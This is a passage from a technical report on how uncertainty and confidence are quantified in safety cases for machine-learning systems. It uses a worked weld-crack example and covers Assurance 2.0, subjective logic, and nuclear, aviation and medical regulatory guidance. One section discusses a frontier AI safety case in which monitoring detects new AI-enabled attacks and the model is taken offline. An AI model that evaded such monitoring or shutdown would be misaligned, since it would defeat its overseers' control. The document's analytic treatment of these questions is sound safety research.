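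The evidence on intervals and prediction sets is thinner. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds no clear account of how prediction sets change decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. A set such as "fatigue or corrosion" makes it obvious that two answers remain possible, which a single label with 80% confidence may not. But it does not determine what to do next. In theory, a set suits an operator who wants the best worst-case result and so plans for the faster-growing type of crack. An operator who weighs repair costs against risk would also need the probability of each cause, such as 20% for corrosion.

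### Evidence on engineers and assessors

Most participants in these experiments were lay people, with some doctors and people evaluating nurse schedules. None were design engineers or safety assessors. Xia and colleagues found that there is much less research on how uncertainty affects people and organisations than on estimating it inside a model, partly because the outcomes are harder to measure.

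Results from the other groups may not carry over to safety assessors. The medical trial took 24 minutes on average, and participants saw each question once. An assessor may spend weeks on a safety case, can demand more tests and has to justify the verdict in writing. These conditions may protect against quick agreement with a shaded word, but they may do less against object drift, since an assessor usually reads figures that several people have already summarised.

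Trials could measure this, as some medical studies already do for AI advice in general. In one, described in the review of ear infections, ten trainee doctors classified 71 images before and after seeing a model's prediction, and their accuracy rose from 82.9% to 90.0%. For safety cases, researchers could plant a fault in each form of report, such as leaving the link between the depth reading and the growth rate out of the budget, and count how many assessors find it in each. In the weld example, leaving aside the other errors, that omission makes the chance of exceeding the limit look twenty times smaller than it is.

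## How does a safety case use an uncertainty figure?

Suppose another weld in the plant has a shallower crack. The chain forecasts a depth of 4.5 mm in five years, with the standard deviation of 0.99 mm from the uncertainty budget, so the chance of exceeding 8.0 mm is 0.0002, below the plant's limit of 0.001. An assessor can repeat the calculation, find no mistake and still have good reason to reject the claim that the weld is safe. If all the labels in the training data were 0.3 mm too shallow, the chance would be 0.0014. If the forecast errors followed a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution, it would be about 0.003. Either problem would put the chance above the limit, and the figure of 0.0002 does not show how likely either one is.

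### Uncertainty about an output and about a claim

The 0.0002 expresses uncertainty about an output, which is how deep this crack will get if the models and assumptions are sound. The assessor is also uncertain whether they are sound, which is uncertainty about the safety claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this to weather forecasting. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. The 95% describes how reliable the forecaster's method is, and it is separate from any probability given in the forecast itself.

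Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula that connects the two:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if one can't rely on the argument at all. Suppose that at similar plants, one in 50 cracks of this depth passed the limit within five years, so R₂ is 0.02. With 90% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is 0.0022, eleven times the calculated figure and more than the plant allows. Improving the models until R₁ was zero would only lower it to 0.0020, but raising confidence in the argument to 99% would lower it to 0.0004. In practice R₂ may be little more than a guess, but whenever it is much larger than R₁, even a small doubt about the argument can add more to the overall chance than the calculated risk does.

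### An argument for the weld

A safety case for the plant would cover every weld the chain clears. The table gives a short version of the argument.

| Part | Statement | Evidence | Uncertainty figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Of the welds that the chain clears, at most 1 in 1,000 will have a crack deeper than 8.0 mm within five years | The four claims below | Chance of exceeding the limit |
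| Depth | For the tested steels and scanner, depth readings have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 mm | 200 cracks that technicians cut open | Standard deviation; coverage with its 95% confidence interval |
| Growth | Apart from the effect of the depth reading, predicted growth has a standard deviation of at most 0.06 mm a year | Cracks that others have tracked for years | Standard deviation |
| Combination | The forecast step includes every large source of error and the links between them | Uncertainty budget and an independent recalculation | Sensitivities, dependence and approximation error |
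| Scope | The chain rejects welds outside the tested conditions | Test of the software against the plant's steel records | Upper limit on the share it fails to reject |
| Assumptions | The labels are right on average, 8.0 mm is a safe limit, and nobody changes the scanner or the models | Sources outside the chain | None |

The claims include standard deviations and chances of failure. Confidence levels apply to the tests that supply the evidence. Assurance confidence applies to everything in the table, including the assumptions and the inference from the four supporting claims to the top claim.

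The combination claim is easy to leave out, because each team can show that its own model works. But if the forecast step ignored how the depth reading affects the growth rate, the depth, growth and scope claims could all be true and the top claim could still be false.

The wording of the top claim also affects how much confidence the evidence can justify. Barrett and colleagues describe a choice between a strong claim with lower confidence and a weaker claim with higher confidence. For example, no evidence about the weld chain could justify much confidence in the claim "No cleared crack will pass 8.0 mm", although it is simpler than "at most 1 in 1,000".

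### Weak points in context, evidence and inference

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd look for weaknesses in a safety argument's context, evidence and inferences. The context is what the argument takes as given. If the plant raised the pressure in its pipes, 8.0 mm might no longer be a safe limit, although every figure from the chain would stay the same. Evidence can be weak because a test was flawed or used the wrong cases, such as cracks from only one plant. An inference is weak if the supporting claims could be true while the claim they support is false.

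Their main example is a network that detects pedestrians, and one of its safeguards is a detector for inputs unlike the training data. The safeguard has all three kinds of weakness. Engineers can't define an unfamiliar input precisely, because they have no complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so there is little evidence of how many the detector catches. It is also unclear how many of the network's dangerous errors come from unfamiliar inputs. A better score on a standard test would address only the lack of evidence.

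Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation. One cause can be a test whose mix of inputs differs from the mix in operation. In the earlier example of an uncertainty wrapper, the image model made 15 large errors on 3,600 test cracks, or 0.4%, all of them on the 300 blurred images. If half of the plant's images were blurred, the error rate would be 2.5%. A narrower confidence interval around the 0.4% would not reduce this gap.

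Some remedies change the task. If developers can't define a pedestrian, they can require the car to detect every obstacle or restrict where it drives. Burton and Herd recommend restricting the conditions of use until observations in operation justify loosening them. Each change then requires reviewing the whole argument again. For the weld, developers could start with only one type of steel and only clear images.

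### Listing doubts and answering them

The most direct way to express confidence in a safety case is to list the doubts about it and answer each one. Safety engineers call these doubts "defeaters", and they are one part of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) approaches confidence from four perspectives: whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives challenges, and what risks remain.

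Until somebody resolves the doubt that all the labels are too shallow, Assurance 2.0 treats the depth claim as unsupported, and therefore the top claim as well. The engineers could test it by remeasuring 50 of the labelled cracks. If the differences between old and new measurements have a standard deviation of 0.3 mm, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.04 mm, so a consistent error of 0.3 mm would be obvious. If they find a consistent error, they have to correct the readings or narrow the claim. If they can't remeasure the cracks, they can record the doubt as a residual risk, but they must explain why that risk is acceptable.

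The people who build a system are poorly suited to finding its faults, because they want the safety case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, one each by the team itself, colleagues who did not work on the case, and outsiders. They compare this to a court, where the defence and the prosecution are both biased but in opposite directions. In one example they cite, external reviewers of a missile defence system found that it could launch by accident.

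A list of doubts shows an assessor what people worried about and what they did about it. It doesn't show how much confidence remains, or whether the reviewers stopped because the argument was sound or because they ran out of time. Researchers also disagree about whether resolving a doubt only restores the confidence people had before anyone raised it or justifies more. Barrett and colleagues leave the question open.

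### Probabilities for claims

Another approach is to ask assessors how probable each claim is and calculate the probability of the top claim from their answers. Suppose they are 95% confident in the depth claim, 85% in the growth claim, 98% in the combination claim and 95% in the scope claim. All four have to be true for the top claim to hold. If the doubts about them are independent, the top claim has a probability of 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 75%. Adding the doubts instead (5 + 15 + 2 + 5 = 27%) gives a probability of at least 73%, whether or not the doubts are independent. This is the union bound again, applied to claims instead of processing steps.

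Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend these two calculations for whole safety cases but no longer do so in general. Every extra claim lowers the result, even one that engineers added to make the case more thorough. Their new method chooses the calculation according to how the claims support the one above them:

| Relation between the claims | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold | Multiply the confidences | The weld: 75% |
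| Each supports the whole claim by a different route | Multiply the doubts | 95% and 90% give 99.5% |
| Each covers a separate part of the risk | Average, weighted by share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80%, covering 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, give 90.5% |
| One covers everything that another covers | Take the highest | 95% and 90% give 95% |

The example in the second row is software that should contain no unreachable code. Tests give 95% confidence and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts assumes that the two methods fail independently, so the argument includes a separate claim that they are different enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence in that claim and multiply the combined confidence by it, which gives about 90% overall.

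This result is odd, because the tests alone gave 95%. Multiplying gives the argument no credit if the two methods turn out to be related, although the tests would still provide some confidence. A milder calculation would use 99.5% if the methods are independent and 95% if they are not, which gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. The gap between 90% and 99% comes entirely from what the calculation assumes when a condition fails, so an assessor should check that assumption.

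The probabilities at the bottom of the argument come from judging evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Suppose an outside team would reproduce the forecast 95% of the time if the combination claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A successful reproduction multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by almost five. If the original engineers reran their own spreadsheet, they would get the same answer whether or not the claim were true, so the odds should not change.

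### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, distinguishes between these cases. It describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the share left over for lack of evidence. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability one would give the claim without evidence, often 0.5.

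If r observations support a claim and s count against it, then

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The 2 is the usual choice for a question with two possible answers, and a larger number would make uncertainty fall more slowly. The results below are for the claim that a depth interval will contain the true value.

| Test | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
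|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 of 10 intervals held | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 188 of 200 intervals held | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, assign an opinion to every part of a safety argument and a calculation to every link. "Compositional" means that the opinion about the top claim follows step by step from the opinions below it. The simplest case is one piece of evidence that supports one claim:

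1. The opinion about the evidence is 0.9 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty.
2. If the evidence is sound, the claim follows with 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty.
3. If the evidence is unsound, the claim gets full disbelief. (This is strict, since depth readings can be accurate even if the test of them was flawed.)
4. Belief in the claim is therefore 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Disbelief is 0, and the remaining 0.145 is uncertainty. Of this, 0.10 comes from the evidence and 0.045 from the link.

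For their case study, Herd and colleagues calculated the opinion for a small made-up argument. Its top claim holds only if both supporting claims hold. One has two independent lines of support, though the second line has no evidence yet. The other can rely on either of two safety measures.

| Evidence | Belief in top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
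| Perfect | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |

Even perfect evidence leaves 0.14 of uncertainty, because each link adds a little and the argument has three levels. More testing could not remove it, so the engineers would have to justify the links better or shorten the argument.

With mixed evidence, belief in the two safety measures is 0.76 and 0.57, but belief that at least one of them works is 0.90. The calculation assumes that the opinions come from separate bodies of evidence. If both measures depended on the same data and failed together, that combined belief could be no higher than 0.76. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often violate this assumption, for example when several performance figures come from one dataset or one model. For dependent evidence about a single claim, subjective logic has a different rule that averages the opinions instead of accumulating them, but engineers have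 to know when to use it. If two reports describe the same test in which 9 of 10 intervals held, accumulating them would raise belief from 0.75 to 0.82 without any new evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider subjective logic a poor fit for Assurance 2.0 because they think it combines in one calculation whether an argument is logical, whether it survives objections and how strong it is. They prefer to remove disbelief first, by resolving the doubts, and to calculate probabilities only for arguments that have passed. Herd and colleagues would let some disbelief remain and show it to the reader. This could suit a system still in development, whose safety case will contain unresolved counterevidence for months.

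### Updating confidence during operation

A safety case written before a system enters service can become outdated. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update the opinions in the argument with observations from operation. They attach safety performance indicators to the claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing it counts as evidence against the claim.

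Their case study is a network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before deployment it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.7%. The researchers then ran it in a driving simulator. A frame violated the indicator if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the method updates the opinion about the network's performance in two stages:

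1. It accumulates the new evidence with the old. Ten frames without a violation therefore raise belief slightly and lower uncertainty.
2. If there were violations, it moves part of the belief to disbelief. The share grows with the number of violations.

Without the second stage, two violations in ten frames would lower the test-based belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because the 2,440 earlier cones outweigh ten frames. With two violations, disbelief in the indicator is 2/12, or 0.17. If the second stage moves that share of the belief, belief falls to 0.80 at once. The researchers chose this rule because they wanted a prompt warning, although it departs from Bayesian updating.

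In a simulated run with violations, belief fell and then slowly recovered. Uncertainty also fell, because even bad results provide information. In a run without violations, belief rose. After a short night-time run, much of the uncertainty remained because there were too few frames.

The method starts by treating a recall of 95.7% as 0.956 belief that the network performs well enough, but that belief should depend on the recall required. The test would leave almost no doubt that the network meets a requirement of 90% and would show that it fails one of 99%, yet the method would assign a belief of 0.956 in both cases. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues add some uncertainty for the quality of the data, but this doesn't account for the requirement. A sounder opinion would concern whether recall is above the required value, and a confidence bound from the test could supply the evidence.

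The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone. A car on the road would not have this information, so its indicator would have to rely on something else, such as disagreement with another sensor. The researchers assume that successive groups of ten frames are independent, and they plan to relax this assumption in future work. Neighbouring groups often show the same cones under the same light, so the updated belief is more useful as an alarm than as a probability. An operator could, for example, restrict the system if disbelief stays above a set level for several groups in a row.

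Five-year outcomes for the weld arrive too late to protect anyone. A faster indicator would be how often a technician's ultrasonic measurement differs from the image model's reading by more than 1 mm. Ten measurements a month would give early warning of problems with the depth claim, but not with the growth claim.

Software updates can also invalidate the evidence. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes machine-readable safety claims, each tied to one exact version of a model or dataset and to its test records. When developers combine components, software works out which claims still apply and can block a release that breaks the safety policy. One suggested rule, illustrated with two models that vote, gives a combination of two models the lower of their robustness scores. That rule would be too optimistic for steps in a chain. If two necessary steps succeed 80% and 60%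 of the time, both may succeed as little as 40% of the time.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods in a study for NASA and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results. Researchers had usually shown that a method gave a plausible answer in one example, without running a controlled experiment or comparing the method's results with past systems. When Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly, they got implausible answers.

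In one of these, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Other methods let many strong claims hide a weak one. If 19 claims have 95% confidence and one has 10%, their average is still 91%. The result can also depend on how people divide an argument. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims of 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

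Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would reject an argument with a claim at 10% or 0.01% before anyone calculated a probability. Their method also multiplies by confidence in the hazard list, so lower confidence in the list reduces the result in proportion. They also reply that if a claim is split into ten smaller tests, each would deserve less confidence than one large test. Weighting by risk is a simpler answer, because if the ten claims together keep the weight of the original, the average stays at 72.5%. These replies address the particular counterexamples, but they don't provide evidence that confidence figures match how often safety claims turn out to be true. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since few safety cases are alike and serious failures are rare.

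The objection about shared assumptions is harder to answer. Suppose two tests support the depth claim and assessors have a 10% doubt about each. Multiplying the doubts gives a 1% chance that both tests are wrong. But if half of each doubt concerns the same laboratory, which measured the cracks for both tests, that chance is about 5.3%. A reader can't tell from a final confidence figure of 99% or 95% which calculation the assessors used. Burton and Herd add that all such methods need reliable starting confidence values, and that these values are themselves subjective.

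Precise figures can also silence people who have good reasons for concern. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low. But verbal estimates can be misunderstood, as when decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion. In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a talk on autonomous vehicles, Strigini rejects the advice to stop inventing numbers and simply invest in good design and testing.

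The defenders' best argument is that the numbers show where more evidence would help. In the weld case, raising confidence in the growth claim from 85% to 95% would raise confidence in the top claim from 75% to 84%, while raising confidence in the depth claim from 95% to 99% would raise it only to 78%. The engineers should therefore track more cracks before they cut open more welds. This advice would be the same if the right confidence in the growth claim were 80% or 88%, so it doesn't depend on a precise figure. The 75% is much less reliable, and the evidence doesn't justify comparing it with a required level of confidence.

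So far, few practitioners calculate confidence. Herd and colleagues cite a study in which the main concerns were the extra work and the lack of guidance on how to produce and interpret the figures.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied the earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They examined one small part of the argument, the claim that it would take at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. Three claims support that claim: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and the company takes the model offline within one more day.

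The calculation has seven parts: the three supporting claims, the conditions attached to them, and the condition on the step that joins them. With illustrative values, including only 60% for detection, multiplying the confidence in each part gave 20% overall confidence, and adding up the doubts instead gave zero. Reaching 95% would require about 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could achieve this, because the claims depend on uncertain future events, complex social and technical factors, and AI systems that people do not fully understand. They also note that the parts are not independent, because the same budget, staff and information may serve all three tasks. A full safety case has many more parts than this example.

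The calculation is also stricter than the seven-day claim requires. If detection takes two days but the revision takes only three, the company can still meet the deadline. Suppose the three delays average 0.8, 4.0 and 0.8 days, with standard deviations of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.3 days, and are independent and normally distributed. The company then meets all three separate deadlines only 47% of the time, but finishes within seven days 90% of the time. Here it would be better to put the uncertainty inside the claim and propagate the delays, as the weld forecast does with depth and growth. Assurance confidence would then apply to the assumed delays and to the claim that the company would act on a warning.

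Somebody still has to supply the starting probabilities. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons. Barrett and colleagues tried a version that used language models instead of experts, ran it ten times, and reported the average and the spread. Repeating this procedure is easier than reassembling a panel of experts. A small spread shows that the models' estimates are consistent, but those estimates may still be wrong.

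Even good estimators would have little data for the detection claim, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of attacks that no one has thought of yet. The share of these attacks that monitoring would miss is therefore unknown. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from any remaining doubt, but here the developer knows neither how likely a missed attack is nor how much harm it would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest placing more weight on resilience, by arguing that the harm would stay within acceptable bounds even if detection failed.

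## What do regulators and standards ask for?

An operator would have to satisfy ONR to use the weld chain at a British nuclear plant. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the operator to show how it meets them, so no rule prescribes how to calculate a chain's uncertainty. Inspectors normally judge such cases against established good practice, but good practice for AI is still emerging. Most of what nuclear regulators have published about AI uncertainty comes from workshops and discussion papers, and none of it is binding.

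### The first nuclear sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed technology together before anyone applies to use it. ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes the world's first in nuclear regulation, which ONR ran with the Environment Agency. Their final report, *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, covers a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glovebox and an AI system that helps decide where to inspect a plant for defects.

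The second application is similar to the weld example. Human inspectors, supported by modelling, currently detect about 90% of defects. The AI could advise them, or it could have the authority to rule out inspections it classifies as unnecessary. The original plan also included probabilistic estimates of how long components would last, but this proved so difficult that the organisers moved it to a separate workshop.

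The participants concluded that the precise overall uncertainty of such a system would be "difficult or even impossible" to determine, because the AI's output is an interpretation of both the plant and the uncertain inputs. This was their expert judgement, and they did not try to calculate the uncertainty of a real system. Their conclusion concerns only the precise uncertainty, so an upper limit for stated conditions, like the one an uncertainty wrapper gives, may still be possible.

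The conclusion matters most for safety margins. A conservative estimate errs on the safe side by a known amount, and engineers can't choose that amount without knowing how far off the estimate might be. For the first weld, the forecast of 5.5 mm is 2.5 mm below the limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation must be at most 0.81 mm to keep the chance of exceeding the limit below the plant's maximum of 1 in 1,000. Earlier calculations gave 0.71 mm with independent errors and 0.99 mm with the dependence and the straight-line error included, so an engineer who can't tell which is right doesn't know whether a 2.5 mm margin is enough.

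The participants therefore thought it would be hard to define how conservative an AI's output is. They also considered using AI only for best estimates, which are the most likely values without any margin. These might help staff run the plant, but would be less useful in a safety case because the uncertainty is so high.

The separate workshop on plant data suggested three levels of use. For components with little safety significance, machine learning could inform automated processes. For more significant ones, it could help engineers optimise margins, provided they treat its uncertainty conservatively. For the most significant, ONR thought machine learning would be difficult to use as a primary argument, although it might show how conservative the existing margins are.

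### Assuming that the AI fails

The glovebox group did not think an AI component could currently be given a reliability figure, and worried that such a figure could encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, which rates how reliably a safety function must work, had also failed. Where a failure could have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise users to set the probability of that failure to 1 until techniques exist for assessing the uncertainty inherent in AI.

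This removes the need to propagate the AI's uncertainty, because the safety calculation no longer relies on the AI. Suppose one in 50 cracks of a certain depth would grow past the limit within five years, and a technician with an ultrasonic probe overlooks 1% of those. Even if the image model misses every dangerous crack, the probability that a crack is dangerous and stays in service is 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002, which meets the plant's limit on that probability. But this works only if the technician checks every weld. If the technician checks only the welds that the model flags, and the model misses every dangerous crack, the probability is 0.02.

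The drawback is that the operator gets no credit for a good model. A failure probability of 1 is the most pessimistic assumption possible, but an assessor can see it, unlike margins hidden in separate steps.

The same report advises developers to freeze the model before use and control changes to it, and advises operators to introduce it in phases. When an existing model moves to a new operation, they should assume that the old training data are inadequate unless somebody shows otherwise.

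### Principles from three regulators

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) published joint principles in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The document is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance, and one regulator's acceptance of an AI system would not bind the other two.

The regulators state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. Taken literally, this is too strong, since a test can support an upper limit on the failure rate. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to real use, where conditions may differ from the test and the required failure rate may be far lower than any test can demonstrate. The regulators also doubt that testing alone could give significant assurance for most AI systems, because these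 systems have too many internal states.

They do address chains, but in terms of failures. An AI system may fail in unexpected ways, and the failure may then spread unexpectedly through the rest of the plant, which could significantly alter a traditional failure analysis. In one of their examples, an AI analyses maintenance data for a turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then has more unnecessary shutdowns, each of which can shut down the reactor too, so the reactor's protection systems have to act more often. The AI therefore adds to the risk even though it has no direct safety role.

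The principles contain no formula for carrying uncertainty from one step to the next. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC instead suggest ways to limit what an error can do:

- Conventional software can restrict the AI's output to a range that is safe whatever the AI does.
- Developers can divide the AI into modules with defined functions, so that engineers can trace a fault to its source.
- An independent system of sufficient reliability can deal with the consequences of a failure.

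An output limit would help with the glovebox robot because an engineer can cap the robot's force. It would do little for the weld, since a reading of 4.0 mm is well within the normal range even when the crack is 6.0 mm deep.

The regulators expect documentation to describe the AI's intended use, the tasks it takes over from people and how people can intervene. They also expect test procedures, verification records and user guides, much as for existing systems. They say the uncertainty of the particular AI technology "needs to be clearly understood", but do not specify how to express it.

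### The second sandbox and its two-model chain

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) reports on a second project, which involved more than 20 people from ten organisations, according to ONR's announcement (2026). The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. As in 2023, the findings are not a formal regulatory position.

One proposal is a real chain for inspecting welds. A first model sorts X-ray images into "cleared" and "with defects". A second model sorts the defects into "actionable" and "acceptable". A radiographer then reviews the films with actionable defects, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is the current industry standard, a 90% probability of detecting actionable defects at a 95% confidence level.

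The technical findings, in an annex to the report, don't cover how uncertainty should pass from the first model to the second. The summary of the proposal gives one target and doesn't divide it between the models. The division matters because if each model misses 10% of actionable defects, the chain may detect only 80% of them.

For this chain, the engineers could test both models together, because they don't have to wait five years for the answer. If the chain finds all of 29 independent and representative actionable defects, it meets the target. Testing the models separately takes more evidence. One way is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that each model handles at least 95% of actionable defects correctly. The union bound then covers both the misses and the chance of a misleading test result. Each model would have to handle 72 defects without an error. ONR notes that real defects are scarce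 because manufacturing quality is high.

The target also leaves out false alarms. A model that flagged every weld would have a perfect detection rate. The developers train and test their models only on images of each type of defect, so their tests cannot measure how many defect-free welds the models would flag.

Reviewing a sample of cleared films also catches few of the misses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 welds have actionable defects and the chain misses two. A radiographer who re-examines a random 5% of the cleared films has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two. The sample is more useful for noticing over several months that the models have got worse.

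The other use case, on nuclear waste, includes a different kind of chain, in which an AI picks out certain items by sight and a separate gamma detector checks their radioactivity. The AI currently detects about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong category. The gamma detector can correct a wrong pick, but if it checks only the AI's picks, it can't recover an item the AI overlooked.

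### What the 2026 findings ask for

The annex contains no general list of required evidence. ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will need its own framework, in proportion to the AI's role and its contribution to risk. Several findings still affect how engineers would handle uncertainty:

- **Suppliers.** A supplier may treat its training data or performance figures as intellectual property, so the dutyholder should settle access to this evidence early. For a chain with models from two suppliers, it would need to ask both for results on the same cases, or it can't measure whether their errors are related.
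- **Changes.** Operators should assess how a change affects the inputs, the data quality, the model's behaviour and the safety functions further down the chain. Not every change requires them to repeat all the tests.
- **Choice of errors.** Fewer missed defects usually means more false alarms. The specification should state the balance, because missed defects create safety risks while false alarms create extra work.
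- **Early operation.** If there is much uncertainty about the AI's reliability, operators should start with strict controls and relax them as they learn.

ONR also lists showing levels of uncertainty as one of the things that support the right degree of trust. However, the trials described earlier give little reason to expect that displaying uncertainty alone will improve decisions.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study commissioned by ONR, similarly recommends analysing the whole system, including the people in it, before concentrating on the hazards of the AI component. Adelard is a British consultancy that specialises in safety cases and also helped run the 2023 sandbox. The consultancy considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a model that keeps learning during operation, because one would have to show that every possible change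 in its behaviour is safe.

### The Nuclear Energy Agency's work

The RegLab project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) applies the sandbox idea internationally. Its first round considered an AI that looks for anomalies in live data from a power plant. According to NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, the main conclusion was that explaining the AI's output is not enough for uses with high safety implications, and the plant still needs several layers of protection. The participants also wanted AI systems to come with quantifiable justifications that others can audit.

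The NEA has not published an uncertainty standard. According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), the RegLab report recommends forming a group to develop technical guidance, and this group might consider "uncertainty standards" along with safety limits, explanations and validation. The NEA's own summary lists standards for verification and validation among the priorities but doesn't mention uncertainty.

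The second round examined systems closer to the language-model agents discussed earlier. In May 2026, about 40 people from eight countries met in Korea to examine AI agents that plan maintenance, both under human supervision and fully autonomously. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) announced a public report on the findings.

Another NEA group has done more concrete work on uncertainty, though for single models. It set up a benchmark for predicting critical heat flux, the point at which boiling water stops cooling a hot surface effectively. *Data Collection with Non-Uniform Axial Power for Phase II* (2025) explains that the first phase gave all participants the same data and a blind test, and that one of its four tasks combined model evaluation with uncertainty quantification. Such a benchmark lets people compare different teams' uncertainty estimates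 on the same cases. The RegLab work has no similar benchmark for a chain of AI steps.

### Cars, aircraft and medical devices

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) matter most for road vehicles. ISO 21448, a full standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera system failing to recognise a pedestrian in fog. Developers have to set their own acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and provide evidence on sensing, planning and the complete vehicle function. ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS) from 2024, adds guidance on AI, including its data, its safety requirements and the assurance argument. A PAS needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. Neither document prescribes a formula for carrying uncertainty from perception to planning or sets a general failure rate for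 AI.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. In this non-binding paper, EASA asks applicants to estimate how much a model's performance could fall on new data and to assess the safety of the system that contains the model. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a first set of formal provisions for trustworthy AI.

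Aviation does have a strict numerical safety target, which predates the AI guidance. A failure that could destroy a large passenger aircraft should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Demonstrating this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, so any case for using AI in a function that could fail this way has to rely on the design of the surrounding system.

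The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical device software in January 2025. It recommends that companies report performance with confidence intervals, including for relevant groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device in use. It sets no general accuracy threshold. The FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts had earlier agreed on ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to focus on the performance of the human and the AI together. This principle extends the assessment to the last step of the chain, the doctor's decision, but doesn't explain how to combine the errors of several models.

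ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) also have general standards for AI. Adelard's overview includes ISO/IEC 5469 on functional safety, from 2024, and ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems. Neither is a standard for quantifying uncertainty. The two bodies were still developing one, ISO/IEC TS 25223, in 2025.

### The texts compared

| Text | Status and date | Model or whole chain | What to document | Number |
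|---|---|---|---|---|
| First UK nuclear sandbox | Findings, 2023; not a formal position | Whole system; no method for propagation | Requirements, training data, assumptions, operating limits | Failure probability of 1 if consequences are significant |
| UK, US and Canadian principles | Discussion paper, September 2024; neither requirement nor guidance | Both; mentions spreading failures but gives no method for uncertainty | Intended use, human role, tests, verification, user guides | None |
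| Second UK nuclear sandbox | Findings, April 2026; not a formal position | Whole system; silent on propagation | Evidence in proportion to the AI's role | No general figure; 90% detection at 95% confidence for the weld proposal |
| NEA RegLab, first round | Recommendations, 2026 | Uncertainty standards are a topic for future guidance | Justifications that others can audit | None |
| ISO 21448 | Full standard, 2022 | Complete vehicle function and its parts; no propagation formula | Acceptance criteria, test evidence, remaining risk | The developer sets it |
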